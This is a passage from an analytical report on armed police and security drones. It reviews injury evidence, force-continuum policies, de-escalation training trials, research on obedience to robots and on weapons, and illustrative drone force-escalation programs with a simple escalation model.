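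Harm per use may also differ between drones and officers. An officer can handcuff someone during a standard five-second Taser shock, but a drone can't. Kunz, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Electrical effect on probe wounds after long time exposure*, expect that drones may need to give longer shocks to hold the person until officers arrive. They gave 14 volunteers at an Axon training course shocks of 20 to 30 seconds and found no burns or serious skin injuries. But they studied only wounds, placed the probes by hand on the lower body, and screened the volunteers' health, so their results are little evidence that longer shocks are safe for someone who is frightened, has heart disease, or falls down a staircase.

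There are no injury data on ramming by drones. The nearest evidence is for impact projectiles, which cause their worst injuries when they hit the head and neck, so where a drone strikes may matter as much as how hard. Pepper spray has a better record, but Haar and colleagues found more severe injuries from irritants in enclosed spaces, which would include school corridors and apartments.

In the earlier example, drones prevent one fatal shooting but add 300 uses of pepper spray. At the 4% rate that Petersen and colleagues estimated, those uses would put about 12 people in hospital, with a margin of error from 1 to 21. Most people would probably accept that to save a life. If the drones used Tasers instead, the 13% rate implies 39 people in hospital, and at one death per 850 uses, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one of the 300 people died.

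Such a calculation would still leave out the kind of force that rose in London. Officers there fired their Tasers only twice in a year, and nearly all the added force came from hands, handcuffs and other ordinary means, some of it used by colleagues who carried no Taser. A police department testing an armed drone would therefore have to record all the force officers used at the calls it attended, as well as the drone's own sprays and shocks, and compare the total with the force used at similar calls without a drone.

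## Do force ladders restrain or push upward?

A force ladder may keep officers on the milder steps or lead them to the harsher ones. Nobody seems to have run an experiment in which some officers work under a ladder and others don't. The evidence comes from comparisons of departments with different ladders, studies of departments that changed their rules, and trials of training meant to replace step-by-step thinking.

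### Police have no standard ladder

*Assessing Police Use of Force Policy and Outcomes* (Terrill, Paoline and Ingram, 2011) reports a survey of a random sample of American police and sheriff's departments. The survey's results also appeared in *Examining Less Lethal Force Policy and the Force Continuum*. More than 80% of the departments had a force continuum. Of those, 73% used a plain ladder, 10% used a grid with kinds of resistance along one side and permitted force along the other, and 10% used a wheel that shows the options in a circle around the officer.

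The continuums had between three and nine levels of force, arranged in 123 different ways. Departments disagreed a lot about where to put the newer weapons. Roughly 30% ranked pepper spray with painful holds, another 30% with punches and kicks, and just over a third with batons. Nearly 60% ranked the Taser with batons, a quarter with punches, and 2% with deadly force.

Albuquerque's policy let officers use a Taser on someone who resisted only verbally, while St. Petersburg, Florida, required active resistance. A company that wanted its robot to follow "the police ladder" would have to choose one department's version, and Terrill and colleagues found that departments had chosen theirs without evidence that any version was better than another.

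The steps may not even be distinct. In *Police use-of-force policies should be replaced*, Mourtgos, Adams and Baty summarize their study *Challenging the Ordinality of Police Use-of-Force Policy*. It covers all of the more than 700 uses of non-lethal force that one large department recorded in 2018. The department's ladder allowed pushing and grabbing against passive resistance, and spray, batons and Tasers against active aggression. To test whether officers used force in that order, the researchers scored each kind of force by how much resistance officers faced when they used it. Pepper spray scored below physical force, although the ladder ranked it above, and hands, batons and Tasers scored about the same.

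Mourtgos and colleagues conclude that police should drop continuums and ask only whether force was legally reasonable in the circumstances. But their scores measure when officers use a weapon, so a shove and a baton blow can have the same score despite doing very different damage. The injury figures for spray and Tasers are a better guide to how harsh they are. A programmer can't write "be reasonable" as an instruction, so the designer of an autonomous machine would still need some ranking.

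### Eight departments compared

Terrill and colleagues then studied eight mid-sized and large cities with different policies, using two years of records from each. The table ranks the departments from 1 (best) to 8. Albuquerque didn't record injuries to officers, so the ranks in that column stop at 7.

| Department | Design | Least force for its workload | Least force for the resistance met | Fewest citizens injured | Fewest officers injured | Fewest complaints | Officers' rating of the policy |
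|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbus | Ladder | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Charlotte-Mecklenburg | Ladder | 2 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Portland | Ladder | 7 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 5 (tie) | 7 |
| Albuquerque | Ladder | 4 | 6 | 3 | – | 2 | 2 |
| Colorado Springs | Wheel | 1 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| St. Petersburg | Grid | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Fort Wayne | Ladder | 8 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 5 (tie) | 3 |
| Knoxville | Ladder | 3 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 1 |

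No policy did best on every measure, and Terrill and colleagues declined to endorse or condemn any of them. Colorado Springs comes closest to a test of whether ladders push officers toward more force. It arranged its force options in a wheel, with lethal force next to soft holds, so that officers wouldn't think in steps. Its officers used the least force relative to their workload, as critics of ladders would predict, but the city also had the most complaints and above-average injuries on both sides. Its written policy still listed resistance in rising order, so the city had not fully dropped the ladder.

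The three departments that used the least force for their workload had the three worst rankings for injuries to citizens. This may be because a department that records only its rougher force will show few uses and many injuries. The two departments that injured the fewest citizens ranked the Taser very differently, with Columbus placing it below punches and St. Petersburg just below deadly force, so its position on the ladder doesn't explain the injuries. With only eight departments, any of these patterns could be due to chance.

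### Stricter rules

Force policies differ in how much resistance they require before an officer may use each weapon. *Police Use of Less Lethal Force* (2017) examined 3,340 incidents in three US departments and found that officers under the strictest policy used force less readily. But a department with strict rules may also supervise its officers more closely, and that supervision may explain part of the difference.

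Studies of a single rule change avoid part of this problem. Miller (2008), in *Examining The Effect Of Organizational Policy Change on Taser Utilizations*, analyzed 890 encounters over two years at a department that moved the Taser to a higher step on its force ladder. Officers then used the Taser less often. They believed the change had put them in more danger, but injury rates did not change for officers or suspects.

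In Dallas, by contrast, *Do changes in TASER use policy affect police officer injury rates?* (Womack, Bishopp and Morris, 2016) found a modest rise in officers' monthly injury rate after the city restricted Tasers in 2005. *Evaluating the 4th Circuit's decision to limit officer use of Tasers* (Boehme, Martin and Kaminski) examined a limit imposed by a federal appeals court. Officers used and threatened to use Tasers less, and fewer suspects got hurt, though part of the fall in injuries may only reflect fewer punctures from Taser probes. Officers also threatened people with guns more often, which suggests that restricting one step while leaving the harsher ones alone may push officers up the ladder.

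### Does early force prevent later force?

A ladder's designer has to decide how long to wait before the first physical step, and Terrill and colleagues review two lines of research that disagree about this. Using police records from Miami-Dade, Alpert and Dunham found that officers were more likely to use force the longer an encounter lasted. Early force seemed to reduce the number of incidents involving force, and once an exchange of force had begun, officers had little chance to de-escalate it.

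Terrill's earlier work used observations of officers in Indianapolis and St. Petersburg. Early force led to more force later. Officers were good at calming people who had started to resist, and usually gave them several chances to comply. They did worse with people who weren't resisting, and often used more force than those people's behavior called for.

Terrill's findings favor waiting, while Alpert and Dunham's favor acting early. But the finding about long encounters is weak evidence against waiting, because difficult people take longer to deal with, and encounters with them might end in force more often even if waiting helped.

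### The case for replacing the ladder

The Police Executive Research Forum (PERF), a Washington think tank on police management, calls the continuum outdated. It gives the example of a suicidal person who holds a knife and wants an officer to shoot them. An officer who thinks in steps may decide to answer the knife with a Taser and, if the Taser fails, that a gun is justified. PERF would instead have the officer move back, take cover and ask about something good in the person's life.

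PERF teaches a five-step loop instead, which it adapted from a British model:

1. Find out what is going on.
2. Judge how dangerous it is, and to whom.
3. Check what the law and the department's rules allow.
4. Pick the most suitable response.
5. Carry it out, see what happened and go through the steps again.

The loop can end without force. Cathy Lanier, a former police chief in Washington, D.C., gives the example of a traffic stop that is turning into a fight. The officer already has the driver's license and plate number, so if the public is in no immediate danger, the officer can step back, get a warrant and make the arrest another day.

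The Police Magazine opinion piece *Should Your Agency Resurrect the Use-of-Force Continuum?* also argues that officers who try to climb a continuum's steps may use more force. *Police Executives Propose Dangerous New Use of Force Rules for Line Officers* (2016), from the police union group NAPO, predicted that PERF's principles, an alternative to the continuum, would get more officers injured and killed.

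#### The trials in Louisville and Indianapolis

Louisville, Kentucky, tested PERF's ICAT training course on 1,049 officers in 2019. The two-day course covers encounters with people who are behaving erratically and have no gun. Officers practise taking a "tactical pause" to plan before they act and keeping a "reactionary gap", enough distance to give them time to respond. *Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) De-escalation Training*, a Justice Department review published by CrimeSolutions, describes the trial. Researchers put the city's nine patrol divisions into three groups and randomly chose the order in which the groups took the course, so officers still waiting could serve as the comparison.

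| | Total in 2018 | Estimated effect of the training |
|---|---|---|
| People subjected to force | 458 | −28% |
| Citizens injured | 124 | −26% |
| Officers injured | 80 | −36% |

Applied to the 2018 totals, these estimates mean about 130 fewer people subjected to force in a year, 32 fewer injured citizens and 29 fewer injured officers. The union had predicted the opposite. Force and citizen injuries fell by nearly the same proportion, so the training seems to have led officers to use force less often without making each use safer.

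The department didn't count simple holds that hurt nobody. If trained officers switched from punches to holds, that would be an improvement, but the drop in recorded force would overstate it. Every group had taken the course by late November 2019, so the last months of data include no untrained officers for comparison. PERF wrote the course but says it had no part in the research.

The same lead researchers repeated the trial in Indianapolis, where 1,563 officers took a cheaper eight-hour version without practice scenarios. Engel and colleagues found that 19.6% fewer people had force used against them and 25.2% fewer got hurt, with no significant rise in injuries to officers. Engel, Corsaro and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluation of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) Training* that many of the changes in officers' attitudes had faded four months later, although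 officers kept their better attitudes toward people in crisis. Fewer than 15% said their supervisors reinforced the skills every week. The course may therefore work more by teaching habits, such as keeping a distance, than by changing what officers believe.

New Jersey's results were less encouraging. From the end of 2020, the state combined ICAT with a stricter force policy, training in how to stop a colleague's misconduct, and public data on force. *Examining Police Reforms in New Jersey* (Corsaro, Isaza and colleagues, 2025) covered more than 500 departments and found no consistent reduction in force, injuries or complaints. Corsaro worked on all three evaluations, so rivalry between research teams doesn't explain the difference. The state also changed how it collected force reports in October 2020. If officers then reported more of the force they used, the change could have hidden a real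 decline.

None of these trials compared officers who had a force ladder with officers who didn't. They are good evidence that teaching officers to use time and distance can reduce force, but only indirect evidence that ladders increase it.

### A ladder written as a program

A programmer could write a ladder as a state machine, which is a program that is always in one of a few listed states and changes state only under listed conditions. The program needs five parts:

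- **States:** what the machine can be doing, such as watching, warning or spraying.
- **Triggers:** what has to happen before it moves to another state.
- **Minimum waiting times:** how long it must stay in a state before it may go higher.
- **A step-down rule:** what makes it reduce force.
- **A ceiling:** the harshest thing it may ever do.

The encounter below and both programs are invented illustrations. At two in the morning, a deaf man takes a shortcut through a warehouse yard because the gate is open. He is 40 metres from the gate, looking at his phone, with his back to a security drone. Nobody else is in the yard.

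#### A ladder that only rises

The first program uses a timer and has no step-down rule:

1. When the drone detects a person, it orders them to leave and waits 10 seconds.
2. If the person is still in the yard, it sounds a siren for 10 seconds.
3. If the person is still there, it fires pepper spray and waits 10 seconds.
4. If the person is still there, it rams them, and does so again every 10 seconds until they leave.

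The man hears neither the order nor the siren. At 20 seconds the drone sprays him. His eyes close, so he can't find the gate, and at 30 seconds the drone rams him because he hasn't left. He has threatened nobody and would have left if he had known he should. The spray made it harder for him to obey, and the program uses more force when he doesn't obey.

The timer would also hurt people who can hear. The gate is about 30 seconds away at a normal walk, so the drone would spray a man who had obeyed the first order at once and was still walking out. Longer waits would fix that, but they wouldn't help the deaf man. A second warning wouldn't help him either if it is another sound. If two warnings each fail to reach 10% of people, only 1% miss both when the failures are independent, but the full 10% miss both when the same people can't hear either one.

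The same timer is too slow in an emergency. If the man were attacking a guard with a knife, the drone would spend 20 seconds on speech and sirens first.

#### A ladder that can pause, step down or withdraw

The second program replaces the timer with a test of threat. McLean, Alikhan and Alpert (2023), in *Re-examining the Use of Force Continuum*, argue that resistance alone is a poor reason for force, partly because people who watch the same incident disagree about how much resistance they saw. Some continuums would let police spray protesters who are backing away. McLean and colleagues propose that officers use force only on someone with the ability, opportunity and intent to harm another person.

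| State | What the drone does | When it enters this state | Minimum stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Keeps its distance and alerts a guard and a remote operator | It detects a person | None |
| Warn | Speaks, flashes a light and shows a lit sign from in front | The person stays in the yard | 30 seconds |
| Pause | Backs off and goes quiet while the operator studies the video | The person doesn't react to the warning, or a threat ends | 60 seconds |
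| Spray | Fires one burst, if the operator approves | The person has the ability, opportunity and intent to harm someone | 5 seconds before another burst |
| Withdraw | Retreats to the fence and keeps watching | The pause settles nothing, or two bursts have failed | Until the guard or police arrive |

The drone may go straight from Watch to Spray if someone is under attack. If any part of the threat test stops being true, the drone must return to Pause at once. If a person starts to leave, it goes back to Watch. Spray is the highest step it is allowed to take, so this drone never rams anyone.

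Most of these rules have precedents in policing. In *Police Use of Force Policies Across America*, Sutton and Dahir (2025) reviewed the 2023 force policies of the 100 largest US cities. In 79 cities, officers must try de-escalation before using force, and in 56 they must reduce force as resistance falls. Policies in 47 cities limit Taser use to three five-second shocks. Indianapolis treats each baton blow as a separate use of force that must be justified, and the second program treats each burst of spray the same way. The withdraw state follows the rule in Amnesty International's (2017) guidelines on police force that "retreat must be an option".

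A limit on one step of a force ladder needs careful wording because it can trigger a move to another step. In Saint Paul, officers who have given three Taser shocks must treat the Taser as ineffective and consider another kind of force. In the second program, the next step after spray fails is to withdraw.

Under this program, the drone flies in front of the man and gives its warning. He is reading his phone and doesn't notice. After 30 seconds the drone backs off, and the operator sees that he is walking and typing. The operator lowers the drone into his line of sight. The man looks up, startled, and throws out an arm. Nobody is near enough for him to hurt, so he doesn't meet the threat test and the drone can't spray. He points to his ear, reads the sign and walks to the gate. If he had never looked up, the drone would have withdrawn and a guard would have walked over.

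The second program has drawbacks. A burglar who ignores the sign gets several minutes to steal things, whereas the first program would probably have driven him out within one minute. If two bursts of spray fail to stop a man with a knife, the drone has nothing harsher to use, so the guard has to run or hold him off until the police arrive. Someone also has to judge intent correctly from a video, which is difficult.

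### Which findings apply to code

The research on policies applies fairly well to remote-controlled machines because a person still reads the policy and chooses each step. An operator who sees force options listed on the screen from least to most severe may well think in steps, as PERF fears officers do.

The worry about climbing the ladder is much stronger for code than for officers. Charlotte-Mecklenburg's policy told officers that the ladder was not a step-by-step progression, and officers can ignore a ladder when they see a man pointing to his ear. The first program can't, because it has no rule for moving down the ladder. So even proof that ladders do no harm when officers use them wouldn't show that a rising ladder is safe in software.

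Strict rules should limit a machine's use of its weapon at least as reliably as they limit an officer's, since a program can't decide to bend them. But the program will also apply a bad rule every time, and if 500 warehouses buy it, the same mistake will occur in all of them.

The benefits found in Louisville apply only partly to drones. A programmer can make a drone pause and keep its distance, but the course also teaches officers to listen, recognize a crisis and work as a team. The 28% reduction therefore doesn't show what a pause alone would do for a drone. The reduction also came from officers who used their hands, while a drone's first physical step may be spray.

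The rise in officer injuries in Dallas mostly doesn't apply to robots, because a distant operator can't get hurt, though a guard on the ground still can. The disputed findings about early force are the hardest to apply, because they depend on how people react when an officer grabs or sprays them, and people may react differently to a drone.

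## What happens when a machine confronts a person?

A person who meets an armed robot might leave, freeze, argue or try to hit it. Too few such meetings have happened to show which is most likely. The evidence comes instead from laboratory studies of people near weapons, people taking orders from robots, and people playing a gunman in virtual reality.

### Does the sight of a weapon make people more aggressive?

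Ariel and colleagues blamed the weapons effect for the extra force in the City of London trial. The idea goes back to a University of Wisconsin experiment that Berkowitz and LePage (1967) reported in *Weapons as Aggression-Eliciting Stimuli*. They asked 100 male students to judge another man's work by giving him electric shocks, from one for very good work to ten for very bad. The other man was secretly working with the experimenters. Each student first received one shock or seven, supposedly as the other man's rating of the student's work, and the seven were meant to make the student angry. Some students then found a shotgun and a revolver beside the shock key.

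| On the table | Average shocks given by students who had received one | Average shocks given by students who had received seven |
|---|---|---|
| Guns said to belong to the other man | 2.60 | 6.07 |
| Guns said to belong to someone else | 2.20 | 5.67 |
| Only the shock key | 3.07 | 4.67 |
| Badminton rackets | not tested | 4.60 |

The angry students gave one or more extra shocks when guns were present. The calm students gave slightly fewer, though chance could explain that. Among the angry students, only those who thought the guns belonged to their opponent differed significantly from those with an empty table. Each group had at most 15 people. Berkowitz and LePage excluded the results of 39 other students, 21 of whom had suspected the other man. The story about who owned the guns caused much of the suspicion, so the excluded students probably came mostly from the groups that heard it.

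Three teams reported failed replications in 1971 and 1972. One team, Ellis, Weiner and Miller, told some subjects that the man they were shocking was a police officer. When those subjects were angry, they gave him fewer shocks if there were weapons in the room.

Carlson and colleagues pooled the early studies in 1990 and found that weapons alone had an average effect on aggression close to zero. The psychologist Joseph Hilgard recalculated the average in *the weapons priming effect pt 2* (2016) and got 0.05 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.21 to 0.32. Carlson and colleagues thought two opposite effects were cancelling out, with people who suspected a test holding back and unsuspecting people becoming more aggressive. Hilgard couldn't reproduce that split from their tables.

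A larger meta-analysis, by Benjamin, Kepes and Bushman, covered 78 studies and 7,668 people. On average, weapons increased aggressive thoughts and aggressive behavior but not anger. Some of these averages no longer held after a correction for publication bias, journals' tendency to print positive results. Hilgard found a calculation error before the paper appeared in print. In Retraction Watch's *After losing two video game-violence papers, co-author’s weapons paper is flagged* (2017), Benjamin urges "considerably more caution" about the effect on behavior.

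Benjamin later raised a further doubt in *Postscript to the Preceding* (2024). Benjamin writes that almost all experiments testing whether seeing a weapon brings aggressive thoughts to mind come from one small circle of researchers, who used very similar methods. The only successful outside replication Benjamin could find was an unpublished master's thesis. *The Weapons Effect*, a book chapter by supporters, still maintains that the effect holds for provoked and unprovoked people alike, and even for toy weapons. That looks too confident, because the original experiment found no effect among calm students.

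So although force did rise in London, the weapons effect is a shaky explanation for it. It is also an imperfect guide to how people react to armed robots. In the laboratory the guns lay on a table and threatened nobody, while an armed robot may point its weapon at a person and order them to leave. Fear could make that person run, give in or attack, and none of these experiments tested which.

People may also misjudge whoever carries the weapon. In *Possessing potential weapons (still) heightens anger perception*, Moser, Ellk and colleagues (2025) repeated a study in which people thought that someone holding an everyday object that could kill was angrier than someone holding a harmless one. But the holders were human, and people may not try to judge a drone's mood.

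### Do people obey robots?

A spoken warning works only if people will take orders from a machine. *Would You Do as a Robot Commands* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013) compared a human and a robot in charge of an extremely boring task. The robot pressured people into continuing, though they protested more than those directed by the human. *Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Cormier and colleagues, 2016) reported a later series of experiments in which about half of the participants carried on at a robot's direction after saying they wanted to stop.

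These experiments also compared robots that seemed to act by themselves with robots under remote control. Geiskkovitch, Seo and Young, in *Autonomy, Embodiment, and Obedience to Robots*, found no sign that this difference or the robot's body affected obedience. Whether people think the robot has authority may matter more. If that holds outside the laboratory, people would obey a drone with a human pilot no more than an autonomous one unless they knew that the pilot was, say, a police officer.

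If half the people who hear a robot's warning ignore it, half will face the next step. The real share could be much lower, since walking out of a yard is easier than an hour of tedium, or much higher, since a burglar has more reason to disobey than a student volunteer. Researchers at Old Dominion University have come closer to the real situation with US Air Force-funded studies of robot "peacekeepers". They varied the robot's appearance, its wording, its weapon (including a baton, a Taser, pepper spray and an M-16 rifle), and whether it confronted people or stood guard. They wanted to find out whether such features change how people comply and how long they take, according to Old Dominion University's *ODU Researcher Explores our Trust of Robots*. HDIAC's *Robot Peacekeepers*, the researchers' own article, calls the work an initial step.

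People may be less willing to obey a robot when it threatens them than when it only gives instructions. Jois and Wagner found that people were less likely to comply when a robot punished them, and might not accept that it had any authority to punish. A person who would leave a building because a robot asked them to might therefore refuse if the robot threatened to spray them.

People can also trust a robot too much. In a mock emergency at Georgia Tech, people trusted a robot that had already made mistakes, perhaps because they saw it as an authority figure. People had not trusted such a robot in earlier simulations that lacked a realistic emergency, so any experiment with pretend danger may fail to show how people would act in real danger.

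### A robot against people playing school shooters

*Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg, 2025) tested whether a robot can obstruct a gunman. The participants, recruited at a university, were all men because nearly all school shooters are male, and their average age was 23.5. Wearing headsets, they entered a virtual copy of Columbine High School and had five minutes to shoot as many simulated students and staff as they could. The simulated people ran or hid but never fought back.

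Two autonomous robots, one per floor, tried to interfere with the shooter. "Aggressive" robots raced to where their software predicted he would be in five seconds, and "passive" ones followed him from five metres away. Some robots did nothing more, some added a siren and flashing lights, and some also released puffs of smoke. Of the 172 men who took part, 13 dropped out because they felt physically unwell and seven because the task upset them, and equipment failed for two more. That left 150 men in five groups of 30.

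| Robot | Average number of victims |
|---|---|
| None | 35.2 |
| Aggressive, with no added distraction | 32.1 |
| Aggressive, with siren and lights | 29.2 |
| Aggressive, with siren, lights and smoke | 18.8 |
| Passive, with siren, lights and smoke | 24.8 |

The best robot cut the number of victims by 47% compared with no robot. But McClurg describes the no-robot group in one place as part of this study and in another as coming from an earlier one. If it came from an earlier study, participants weren't randomly assigned between the robot and no-robot groups, so other differences between the groups could explain some of the reduction. For all the robots combined, the reduction was 26%, which was not quite statistically significant after correction for the many hypotheses tested (p = 0.057).

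The effect of smoke is more secure, because it comes from comparing robots within the study. Adding smoke to the siren and lights cut the number of victims by 36%. The siren and lights made players look at the robot more, though that result wasn't statistically significant after the correction either, and they did not clearly reduce the number of victims. So the robot seems to have worked mainly by blocking the shooter's view. This is mildly discouraging for the makers of the school drones, who hope that a distracted attacker will shoot fewer people, but their drones also spray and ram, which the virtual robots did not.

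Smoke could also blind fleeing students and arriving police, a problem McClurg leaves for future work. The simulation also made the virtual robots' task easier, because cameras always gave them the shooter's location and their sensors and motors never failed.

An earlier study found that men playing this role resembled real school shooters in shots fired, accuracy and number of victims, but that doesn't mean they felt similar rage or fear. The players knew that nothing could hurt them, and their instructions were to keep shooting. They had no reason to surrender when a robot arrived or to lose their temper with it. The experiment is evidence about obstruction, but it leaves open whether a drone would make an attacker give up, as hoped, or antagonize one, as EFF fears.

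### When may a person fight back?

Someone who smashes a robot may be acting lawfully. Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023), in *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law*, apply the two main conditions of American self-defense law to robots on the ground:

1. The person must reasonably believe that physical harm is about to happen. They can be wrong about this, as long as the belief was reasonable given what they knew.
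2. Their response must be in proportion to the threat.

The second condition is easy to meet, because a robot is property and has no right to protect itself. A person may be allowed to destroy a robot that shoves them, even if they may not use deadly force against a human who does the same. Zhu and colleagues think the first condition should be easier to meet too, since most people can't tell what an unfamiliar robot is about to do.

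In one of their examples, a robot keeps a polite distance behind someone walking home alone at night, then speeds up to pass. This is acceptable by ordinary standards of robot navigation, but the walker could reasonably feel stalked and hit the robot. In another example, a legged robot bumps into someone at a blind corner and sits down, a pose its designers chose as harmless. The person doesn't know that and may think the robot is preparing to do something else.

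People have signals for backing down that courts recognize. In *Rowe v. United States*, a man kicked someone and then stepped back, and the other man attacked him with a knife. The Supreme Court found that stepping back had restored his right to defend himself. A drone's two-metre retreat may be meant the same way, but nobody has taught the public to read it that way. So a drone that pauses should probably also announce that it is backing off.

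Zhu and colleagues are writing about delivery and other public robots, and they think the argument is weaker for drones that stay far away. The argument would also change for police robots, because people generally have no right to fight off lawful police force. A private security robot doesn't get that protection automatically. If it approaches a lost visitor at night and the visitor hits it with a bag, the visitor may be acting in lawful self-defense. A robot programmed to count any blow as resistance would still respond with pepper spray.

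### What distance does to the operator

Distance removes the operator's fear, which can keep them from using force in a panic. But it may also remove two restraints on using force, the sight of someone suffering and the risk of being hurt in return.

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s are the classic evidence that people are less willing to hurt someone when they are close to the suffering. An experimenter told people to give a man what they believed were increasingly dangerous shocks. When the man was in another room, 65% gave the highest shock. When he was in the same room, 40% did, and when they had to press his hand onto the shock plate, 30% did. But Milgram's subjects were never in danger themselves, so distance could only make them harsher. For a police officer facing a gunman, distance would also reduce fear, and the experiments don't show whether that would matter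 more than the loss of sympathy.

#### Dallas, July 2016

On July 7, 2016, a protest in Dallas against police brutality was ending when Micah Xavier Johnson opened fire on the officers there. He killed five and injured nine other people, then held off the police for hours from an alcove in El Centro College. After negotiations failed, officers drove a bomb-disposal robot carrying explosives towards him and detonated them, killing him. The police chief, David Brown, said the other options would have exposed officers to grave danger. A grand jury declined to charge anyone, and many people praised Brown's handling of the standoff, according to *Police can now legally use killer robots and they've already deployed them* (Har and Lauer, 2022).

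Supporters of police robots can say that the robot spared officers from charging a man who had already killed five of their colleagues. That is a real benefit, and he might well have died in such a charge anyway. But even though the robot's operator was safe, the police used the robot to end the standoff, when it could also have helped them prolong it. They may have had good reason, since other officers were still near a man with a rifle.

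Robots used less force in two Maine standoffs, but people then shot the suspects. In Dixmont in 2018, police sent a robot with a small charge to knock down an outside wall, and the explosion collapsed the roof. The man inside was shot twice afterwards and survived, and the state later settled his lawsuit over the explosives. In 2020, Maine police blew the door off a house. The suspect came out through the gap and fired a weapon, and police shot him dead. Both standoffs might have ended in gunfire without a robot. Still, each shooting came just after a charge meant only to open a building, so violence can continue after a robot's "mild" step ends a standoff.

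#### What operators see

Even holding a gun may affect judgment. *Wielding a gun increases judgments of others as holding guns* tested an earlier claim that people holding a gun are biased towards seeing guns in other people's hands. It did not reproduce the result on the original measure of bias but found a small effect on other measures. In Colorado State University's *Wielding a gun makes a shooter perceive others as wielding a gun* (2020), the researchers estimate that this effect would cause about 1,000 mistakes in 100,000 meetings between armed officers and unarmed people. Operating a robot from a distance might remove this source of error, because the pilot holds a controller instead of a gun, though controlling a weapon may be enough to cause it.

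Military drone crews are the obvious comparison, and one of their worst errors occurred when the crew had plenty of time and was in no danger. In February 2010, a Predator crew in Nevada watched three vehicles in Afghanistan for hours and mistook the passengers for fighters. American helicopters then attacked, killing as many as 23 civilians. Military investigators blamed the drone crew's inaccurate reporting, among other failures.

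The error partly carries over to policing. A police pilot also watches a screen, often in a team that already has a theory about the person on it. But the military crew's job was to protect soldiers on the ground by finding enemies, and it had no way to speak to the passengers. A police operator can fly a drone close to someone and use it to ask what they are holding. This is a real advantage over a military crew, but an operator who only watches still has much the same problem.

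### How two sides can drive each other up

Each side in a confrontation reacts to the other, so a small difference in how strongly they react can decide whether it fizzles out. A simple model shows why. Let M be the machine's force and P the person's, on an invented scale where 0 is no force, 2 is a very aggressive order or a light shove, and 10 is deadly. In each round the person reacts to the machine, and then the machine reacts to the person:

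P = p + rM

next M = sP

Here p is the force the person would use anyway, r is how strongly they react to the machine, and s is how strongly the machine reacts to them. Putting the first equation into the second gives

next M = sp + rsM

The machine's force stays the same from round to round if M equals sp / (1 − rs). Call that level M*. Subtracting it from both sides gives

next M − M* = rs(M − M*)

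So each round multiplies the gap between M and M* by rs. If r and s are positive and their product is below 1, the gap shrinks and force settles at M*. If the product is above 1, the gap grows and both sides keep escalating. If the product is exactly 1, there is no steady level, and force rises by sp every round.

In the table, the person starts slightly hostile (p = 1) and reacts fairly strongly (r = 0.8). The machine opens with a force of 2. Each cell gives the machine's force, then the person's.

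| Round | Restrained machine (s = 0.5) | Matching machine (s = 1) | Harsh machine (s = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0, 2.6 | 2.0, 2.6 | 2.0, 2.6 |
| 2 | 1.3, 2.0 | 2.6, 3.1 | 3.9, 4.1 |
| 3 | 1.0, 1.8 | 3.1, 3.5 | 6.2, 5.9 |
| 4 | 0.9, 1.7 | 3.5, 3.8 | 8.9, 8.1 |
| Eventually | 0.8, 1.7 | 5.0, 5.0 | no limit |

The harsh machine passes the deadly level in round 5, against a person who started with almost no force. The matching machine never spirals, but it ends at two and a half times its opening force, even though using exactly as much force as the other side sounds fair. Only the restrained machine brings force down. The timer in the warehouse example would be worse than all three, because it raises M even if P stays at zero.

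The disagreement between supporters and opponents of graded machines is partly about r. Supporters expect force to make people back down, which would make r negative. With r = −0.4, the opening force of 2 cuts the person's force from 1 to 0.2, and the restrained machine has little more to do. Opponents expect people to resist out of anger or fear, which would make r positive. Both are probably right about some people. A company can choose s but not r, and its machine will meet drunk people as well as tired commuters. If the most reactive person it is likely to meet has an r of 2, s has to stay below 0.5.

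Distance affects how strongly an operator reacts to an attack (s). It can weaken the reaction by removing fear, but it may also strengthen it by removing sympathy.

Some experimental evidence supports the loop. In *Both partners’ negative emotion drives aggression during couples’ conflict*, couples played a reaction-time game in which the winner of each round chose how strong a blast the loser would get. Partners' choices were closely correlated, at 0.90 in a repeat of the study. This correlation doesn't measure how strongly each person reacted, so it can't show whether a spiral would follow. The researchers also made some players take a break before choosing, which led to slightly weaker blasts when tempers were high. Couples know each other, whereas a trespasser faces an unfamiliar drone, but the result gives some reason to build a pause into a machine.

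### Waiting for a threshold

A machine can also ignore low levels of resistance. Suppose the harsh machine above responds only if the person's force reaches 3, and otherwise stops using force. If it opens with a force of 2, the person answers with 2.6 and the machine stops. The person then falls back to 1, and the spiral never starts. But if the machine opens with 3, the person answers with 3.4, which is over the threshold, and the machine responds with 5.1. The threshold prevents a spiral only if the opening move is mild, in this case below 2.5.

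Rodríguez and White (2023), in *An analysis of protesting activity and trauma through mathematical and statistical models*, use a similar threshold in a model of protest policing. The crowd consists of moderates, who are peaceful, and agitators, who may turn violent once social tension is high enough. Police start using force or making arrests after protesters have committed a set number of violent acts. In the model, moderates turn into agitators faster as the police's share of the total violence rises.

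With 500 moderates, no agitators and no police action, the simulated protest ended peacefully. When the police began with a single act, such as one arrest, the number of agitators jumped and both sides became more violent. Having the police tolerate more violence before using force helped a great deal. In runs where a fifth of the crowd were very easily provoked agitators, police force dropped from a large amount to zero once the police tolerated nine violent acts, because the protesters never committed more than nine.

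Having no police present at first had a different effect from having tolerant police. In another set of runs, also with a fifth of the crowd as agitators, protesters committed about 2.5 violent acts on average when the police were there from the start and about 15 when they arrived late. Police acts rose from about 10 to 50. The model's results therefore support having police arrive early and tolerate a lot.

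Rodríguez and White did not fit the model to real protests, and one assumption may exaggerate the effect of crossing the threshold. The simulated police respond to the total number of violent acts so far, which can never fall. Once the total crosses the threshold, they keep using force until the crowd has left, even if everyone has calmed down. Police who stopped using force when the violence stopped would probably do less damage after crossing the threshold. A machine that responded to a running total of past offences would have the same flaw if that total could never fall.

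They also studied American protests from January 2020 to March 2021. Each protest at which police used tear gas or projectiles such as rubber bullets was associated with about 19 more protests the next day and 16 more a week later. Force at a single protest is unlikely to have caused that many others. The period includes the summer of 2020, when anger over police killings could have produced both larger protests and harsher policing. The pattern fits the view that force inflames crowds but is weak evidence for it.

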